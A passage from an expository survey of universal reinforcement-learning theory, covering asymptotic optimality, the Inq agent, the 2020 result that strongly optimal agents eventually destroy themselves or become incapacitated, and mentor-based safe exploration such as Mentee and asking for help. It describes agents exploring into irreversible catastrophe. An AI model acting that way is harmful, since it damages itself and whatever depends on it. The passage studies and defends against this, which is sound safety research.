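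The argument is convincing for the class of all computable environments. For a finite list of candidates, the bounds of 2013 and 2014 are also objective and non-trivial, so Leike's conclusion depends on requiring the larger class. He and his co-authors also admit a weakness in the criterion he is left with. It does not depend on what an agent does in any finite stretch of time, so an optimal agent "can be arbitrarily lazy".

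### When mistakes can be undone

Under one more assumption, asymptotic optimality says something about total reward. Leike and colleagues call an environment $\nu$ recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\nu}_{\nu}\left[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})\right]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})\right]\right|\to 0 .$$

The first term is the value available at step $t$ to an agent that has acted optimally so far, and the second is the value available to one that has followed some other policy $\pi$. In a recoverable environment, even the worst past actions eventually make no difference to an agent that switches to the best policy. They proved that in such an environment, given some conditions on the discount function, any policy that is optimal in mean has sublinear regret, meaning that the average reward it loses per step, compared with following the best policy from the beginning, goes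 to zero.

How strict the recoverability assumption is depends on the discount function. For example, an environment might give a reward of 1 at every step, except that recovering from a mistake can take five steps without reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent loses 41% of the available value over those five steps at any age, so the environment is not recoverable. The weights $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ have a horizon that grows roughly with the square root of age. With these weights, the loss is about 22% at step 100, 2.5% at step 10,000 and 0.25% at step one million, so the environment is recoverable. Geometric discounting, the usual choice, satisfies the theorem's other conditions but makes recoverability very hard to meet.

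Without recoverability, even the policy that maximises discounted reward in a known environment can have regret that grows in proportion to time, because a gain now can outweigh a permanent loss later when rewards are discounted.

### Inq: strong optimality with a randomised policy

Until 2019 nobody knew whether any agent could be strongly optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance. Cohen and colleagues then proved that their Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq) is strongly optimal in all of them if its effective horizon is bounded, as it is under geometric discounting.

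This does not contradict the 2011 theorem, whose proof relies on a step after which the policy never again explores for a whole block. A randomised policy may not have such a step, because it can explore forever with a probability that goes to zero.

A plain $1/t$ chance of exploring at step $t$ is not enough, since two explorations in a row then happen only finitely often. A slower decline such as $1/\log_2 t$ solves this problem, because the sum of $1/(\log_2 t)^m$ diverges for every $m$, so runs of every length keep recurring. But suppose an environment offers the chance to learn only at steps $2^2, 2^4, 2^8, 2^{16}$ and so on. The probabilities of exploring at those steps add up to

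$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{16}+\dots = 1,$$

so the agent may well miss all the later chances. Weak optimality forgives such rare failures, but strong optimality does not.

Inq ties its exploration to what it can still learn and not to the date. For every length $m$, it considers the $m$-step plan with the highest expected information gain, which Cohen and colleagues call an expedition. It considers expeditions that would start now and those that it could have started up to $m-1$ steps ago. At each step it takes the action that a given expedition prescribes with probability

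$$\rho = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, V^{\mathrm{IG}}\right\},$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the expedition's expected gain when it began and $\eta$ is a constant. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward. There are $m$ possible starting points for each length, so expeditions of length $m$ get a total probability of at most $1/(m(m+1))$, and these ceilings add up to exactly 1 over all lengths.

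BayesExp commits to an exploration, and its value drops each time. Inq decides at every step whether to continue, so it never has to expect a long sacrifice. This makes long expeditions extremely rare. For a ten-step expedition, the probability $\rho$ of choosing it at a given step is at most 1/1,100, so the probability of choosing it ten times in a row is below one in $10^{30}$.

The optimality proof rests on the limited supply of information. Inq's prior favours simple environments slightly more than AIXI's does, which keeps its entropy finite. Inq completes an $m$-step expedition with probability at least $\rho^m$, and the expedition's expected gain is at least $\rho/\eta$. At each possible start it can therefore expect to learn at least $\rho^{m+1}/\eta$. Summed over starts that lie $m$ steps apart, these amounts cannot exceed the entropy of the prior:

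$$\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\left[\rho_t^{\,m+1}\right] \leq \eta \cdot \text{entropy of the prior}.$$

This expectation is calculated under Inq's own beliefs. In the true environment, the expected sum is at most that value divided by the environment's prior weight, so it is still finite, and $\rho$ must go to zero.

The upper bound $1/(m^2(m+1))$ on $\rho$ is fixed, so $\rho$ can vanish only if the expected gain does. In the limit, Inq expects to learn nothing from even the most informative $m$-step plan, and it can predict the results of every such plan. If the horizon is bounded, some fixed $m$ covers nearly all of the discounted weight, so the plan Inq believes best is nearly optimal. Inq almost always follows that plan because its total probability of exploring also goes to zero.

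### The grid-world test

Cohen and colleagues compared an approximate Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling in simulated grids of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. One cell held a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent entered. They used a discount factor of 0.99 and $\eta = 1$, let each agent plan six steps ahead with 600 simulated continuations, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The three agents did about equally well on the small grid. On the large grid, Inq matched BayesExp, and both beat Thompson sampling.

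The authors attribute the difference to the short planning range. When the Thompson sampler draws an environment whose dispenser is more than six steps away, its planner finds no reward and it moves at random, while the other two agents always have a reason to visit new cells. With a discount factor of 0.99, 90% of the weight lies within the next 229 steps, so all the agents planned over far less than their effective horizon. The test supports information gain as a practical guide to exploration, but it cannot show any benefit of strong over weak optimality, because that difference concerns behaviour in the limit.

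### What became of the 2011 questions

BayesExp answers two of the 2011 questions. It works in stochastic environments, and it makes a Bayesian agent like AIXI weakly optimal by adding exploration, though it uses planned exploration instead of random bursts. Together with the negative result in Lattimore's thesis, it also shows that a deterministic agent can be weakly optimal exactly when the discount function's effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

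In 2019 it was still unknown whether randomised agents need a bounded horizon to achieve strong optimality. A bounded horizon is enough, and Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that it is also necessary. Inq eventually predicts any fixed number of steps ahead, but it may not be able to predict $t$ steps ahead at step $t$, as a horizon that grows with the agent's age would require.

No computable agent is weakly optimal for the full class of environments, even if it can toss coins. Leike showed that a weakly optimal agent can be limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses at the agent's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but never signals that it has settled. AIXI, which lacks the optimality guarantee, is not limit computable, so it is harder to approximate in this sense.

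## From 2020: the argument that guaranteed optimality makes exploration unsafe

The asymptotically optimal agents described so far never permanently stop exploring. In 2020 Cohen and colleagues proved that, where an agent can do itself permanent harm, the optimality guarantee itself makes exploration dangerous, whatever the agent's design. Roughly, a strongly optimal agent will eventually destroy itself unless it first loses the ability to do so.

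Kosoy (2019) had already pointed out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms designed for low regret in sufficiently general classes of environments have a similar problem, because they eventually enter every trap they encounter. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker standard that ignores whatever the agent has already lost, so it might have left room for caution.

### Events that stay within reach

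An event, in this theory, is any set of infinite histories, such as all those in which the agent wrecks its own hardware. A context is a set of finite histories that a program can recognise, such as "the agent is standing at the edge of a cliff". An event is accessible infinitely often if there is some context, some computable plan, some number of steps $k$ and some probability $\varepsilon > 0$ such that:

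- the context occurs infinitely often;
- whenever it occurs, following the plan for $k$ steps causes the event with probability greater than $\varepsilon$.

If no such combination exists, the event becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated when its own destruction becomes inaccessible.

They also need to assume that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1, the highest possible value. They call this assumption No Heaven. The environment may still give the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it does not give close to the maximum for nearly all of the agent's effective horizon.

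Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly optimal, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. For a weakly optimal agent, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, where "regularly" means that the context takes up a share of all time steps that stays above zero. The weak theorem therefore does not cover a danger that arises only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because ignoring such rare opportunities does not affect the long-run average.

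Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destruction" undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. Either definition becomes awkward if the agent has arranged for a copy of itself to carry on elsewhere. The theorems cover every event, so they hold under any definition.

### Why the agent has to try everything

The proof depends on a "try everything" lemma: if a context recurs forever, a strongly optimal agent carries out every finite computable plan from that context infinitely often.

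Suppose the true environment never gives a reward above 0.9 per step, and the agent completes some three-step plan only seven times, although it keeps getting the chance. Consider a second environment that is identical until the agent completes the plan an eighth time, and then gives a reward of 1 at every step. This environment is computable, because its program needs only the program of the true environment, the plan, a test for the context and a counter. As in the 2011 proofs, the agent cannot tell the two environments apart and acts the same in both.

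Consider the moments when the agent has taken the first two steps of the plan and could complete it with a third. In the second environment, completing the plan is worth 1, and the agent gets at most 0.9 by not doing so. A strongly optimal agent can leave a gap of 0.1 only finitely often. If it takes the first two steps infinitely often, it must therefore also take the third infinitely often. The same argument, applied to shorter plans, shows that it takes the first step infinitely often and then the second. (A randomised agent also gets some value from the chance that it will complete the plan later, but this chance shrinks to zero on any history where it never does.)

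The No Heaven assumption ensures that the promised reward is a real improvement. If the agent's value were already approaching 1, the agent would lose nothing in the limit by never trying the plan again.

The theorem for strongly optimal agents follows quickly from the lemma. If destruction stays accessible, the agent carries out the destructive plan infinitely often, each time with at least an $\varepsilon$ chance of destroying itself. Its probability of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound falls below one half after 69 attempts and below 1% after 459.

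### A gap in the weak version

For weakly optimal agents, the same proof works only when a single action can cause the event. For longer plans, the proof would have to show that the agent often reaches the last step and stops there. The published argument shows only that this happens infinitely often, which weak optimality allows.

A counterexample shows that the gap matters. In it, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2, a risky action gives a reward of 0, and two risky actions in a row destroy the agent. The discount factor is 0.4. The agent takes a risky action with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, but never takes two in a row. If it observes anything other than the expected rewards, it switches permanently to BayesExp.

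Even if two risky actions led to a reward of 1 forever, the sequence would be worth only 0.4 at the start, because the first risky action gives no reward. Playing safe is worth 0.5. Completing the sequence could benefit the agent only just after a risky action, and those moments are too rare to affect the average. The agent is therefore weakly optimal, and it never destroys itself, though it could at any time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same construction needs a sequence of eight risky actions.

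The weak theorem therefore holds for dangers one action away but needs a further condition for longer plans. This limit does not make the known agents safe. Cohen and colleagues state that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything, even in environments that violate the No Heaven assumption.

### How soon, and how bad

The theorems give no time scale. "With probability 1" refers to an infinite life, over which even an agent that never explores will come to harm if it faces a constant accident risk of one in a billion per step. The lemma adds that a strongly optimal agent itself seeks out the danger.

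How soon the agent hits a danger depends on how hard the danger is to reach. The burst agent of 2011 takes about 24 random actions in its first thousand steps, so if one of its two actions is deadly, it will very probably have taken the deadly one by then. But if reaching the danger requires one exact sequence of 23 actions, the agent could take an extremely long time to hit it.

A recent agent allows a more precise estimate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, introduced AIQI, which learns to predict the reward that follows each action without building a model of the environment. Provided that the true pattern of its returns is among the hypotheses it considers, the gap between its value and the best possible eventually stays below any chosen $\varepsilon$. To achieve this, AIQI takes a random action with a fixed probability $\tau$ forever, where their theorem requires

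$$\tau \leq \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10}.$$

For a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the highest permitted rate is one random action in 1,000 steps. With two actions available, AIQI then takes each with probability at least 1/2,000 at every step. If one action is always deadly, the agent has at least an even chance of destroying itself within about 1,400 steps. A danger that requires ten exact actions in a row could take around $10^{33}$ steps to trigger. Since AIQI's exploration rate never falls, it tries everything in any environment, with or without the No Heaven assumption.

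"Incapacitated" also covers very different outcomes. Cohen and colleagues admit that nobody would use the word for a chess program that cannot destroy itself. They defend it for advanced agents in the real world, because an agent that lost every means of destroying itself would lose many other abilities too. They compare this with mental hospitals, where a patient can use even a pen for self-harm. But an agent also counts as incapacitated if it has moved away from every danger or its world has become safer.

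The formal definition is broader still. Suppose the agent repeatedly gets opportunities to destroy itself, with chances of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. No fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ is below all of these chances, so destruction counts as inaccessible, yet an agent that takes every opportunity has a 50% chance of destroying itself. Also, if the agent could either destroy itself or make itself permanently safe, the theorem does not determine which happens first. It rules out only that both possibilities stay open forever.

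### Agents that know something in advance

The lemma applies to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment. Such an agent has to allow for a world in which stepping off a roof leads to a fall the first seven times and to paradise the eighth. People do not test such possibilities, because they are confident that the laws of physics will not change tomorrow. An agent with similar knowledge could explore only things whose results are uncertain but very unlikely to be disastrous, as a driver does when trying a new route home.

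This is a good objection to applying the theorem directly to practical systems, but an agent that stops testing some possibilities is no longer guaranteed to be optimal in environments where those possibilities are real. Many real uncertainties, such as the long-term effects of a new technology, are also harder to dismiss than a change in the laws of physics.

In the forum discussion *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, one commenter proposes assuming a weaker form of prior knowledge, namely a baseline policy that, barring a catastrophe, never strays so far from the best course that returning would take too long. The commenter thinks this is approximately true of the real world because most actions that seem reasonable have no important irreversible consequences. That is plausible for everyday decisions, but it assumes someone can tell which actions are reasonable, which an agent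 without prior knowledge cannot do.

The theorem also suggests that AIXI may have good reason to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues call it "reasonable behavior" for AIXI to decide at some point that exploration is not worth the risk. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

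This defence of AIXI is only partly convincing. In the examples where AIXI stops exploring, exploration is not dangerous, and the agent gives up a large permanent gain to avoid a small temporary loss. Leike's contrived prior, under which AIXI does nothing, shows that whether its caution is sensible depends on its initial beliefs. Other theorists still regard its lack of exploration as a defect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, to make AIXI asymptotically optimal, but this would also bring back the danger of exploring.

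### Mentee: leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, a Bayesian agent that never explores by itself. At each step it either takes the action with the highest expected reward or lets a mentor choose. The mentor can be a person or an existing system. It need not be close to optimal, but it must be trustworthy about the dangers in question, as a pilot would be for flying.

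Mentee decides when to defer in much the same way as Inq decides when to explore. It estimates how much it would learn, about both the environment and the mentor's policy, from $m$ steps under the mentor's control. If $G$ is the gain it expected when such a period could have begun, that period adds

$$\frac{\min\{1,\ \eta\,G/m\}}{m^2(m+1)}$$

to the probability of deferring now, where $\eta$ is a constant that sets how readily Mentee defers. The total runs over all lengths $m$ and, for each length, over the $m$ starting points from which the period would still be under way.

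If Mentee's effective horizon is bounded and its prior includes the true environment and the mentor's true policy, then its probability of deferring goes to zero, and in the limit its value is at least as high as the mentor's. The probability goes to zero because, as with Inq, there is only a finite amount to learn. Mentee's value at least matches the mentor's because, once little remains to learn from the mentor, Mentee can predict what the mentor's policy would earn and would switch to it if its own plan earned less.

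These guarantees do not make Mentee safe overall. Its exploration is as safe as its mentor, but Cohen and colleagues warn that its attempts to earn reward may end in disaster if it generalises badly from what it has seen. The second guarantee would still hold after such a disaster, because it compares Mentee with the mentor starting from Mentee's current situation, even if that is a trap.

They tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with reward dispensers at least five moves from the start. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap received a penalty of 30 at every step from then on. An agent that enters five unexplored cells has about a one-in-three chance of avoiding every trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

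Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its own mentor, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. The last three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on 6.7 ± 2.5% of steps.

The result shows that an agent can learn from a safe but aimless mentor and then surpass it. It is weaker evidence against Bayesian agents that avoid risk, because Cohen and colleagues did not test any. The agents initially gave each cell a 25% chance of containing a trap, so entering an unknown cell meant an expected loss of at least 7.5 per step, against a possible gain of at most 1. A plain Bayesian agent with these beliefs would have stayed where it was and earned nothing, which is far better than falling into a trap.

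### Other ways of learning from a mentor

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning offers a stronger guarantee in a narrower setting. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about an environment with finitely many states, and can delegate any action to an advisor. The advisor never enters a trap, and takes an optimal action with at least some small fixed probability. The agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis not yet ruled out, and otherwise delegates.

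Kosoy measures regret from the start, so the full loss from entering a trap counts. As the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, the bound on normalised regret shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, while the bound on the number of delegations grows in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Making the agent's horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, 10,000 times longer therefore cuts the regret bound to a tenth and multiplies the delegation bound by ten.

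Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, returned to general environments and addressed the danger that Mentee leaves open. Their agent collects its most probable models until their total probability reaches $\beta$, say 95%, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value among those models. It defers to a mentor when the mentor might do much better, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero. Its value also eventually at least matches the mentor's, and its probability of deferring goes to zero.

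Their safety proof reverses the "try everything" argument. For any event $E$ that has never happened, they consider a model that matches the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. No observation can refute this model before $E$ happens, so its weight remains a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the true environment's weight. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent always takes this model into account and so avoids causing $E$. With $w(\mu)$ as the prior weight of the true environment, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own action is at least

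$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

The designers do not have to describe $E$ or even think of it, as long as the agent's class of models includes programs that could recognise it. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If $w(\mu)$ is $2^{-20}$ and $c_E$ is $2^{-10}$, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be within about $10^{-11}$ of 1. Letting the mentor act for a period beforehand can help by raising the weight of the true environment. The agent is also just as reluctant to cause good unprecedented events as bad ones. Finally, no practical algorithm can compute its beliefs in general environments.

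Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, rather than relying on Bayesian beliefs. Even so, they prove that in the worst case an agent must keep asking for help at a steady rate or it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard sense, the agent can make both its rate of asking and its total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's go to zero as the time horizon grows.

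*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Its environments can have infinitely many states and permanent mistakes, but what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The paper compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and follows a separate path, so an agent that ruins its prospects is still judged against the reward the mentor earns on that path. The agent's average loss per step relative to the mentor goes to zero, and so does its rate of asking for help.

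That rate can fall very slowly. If a situation takes $n$ numbers to describe, the bound on the number of questions in $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With ten numbers, and ignoring constants, the bound allows the agent to ask for help on more than half of its first million steps.
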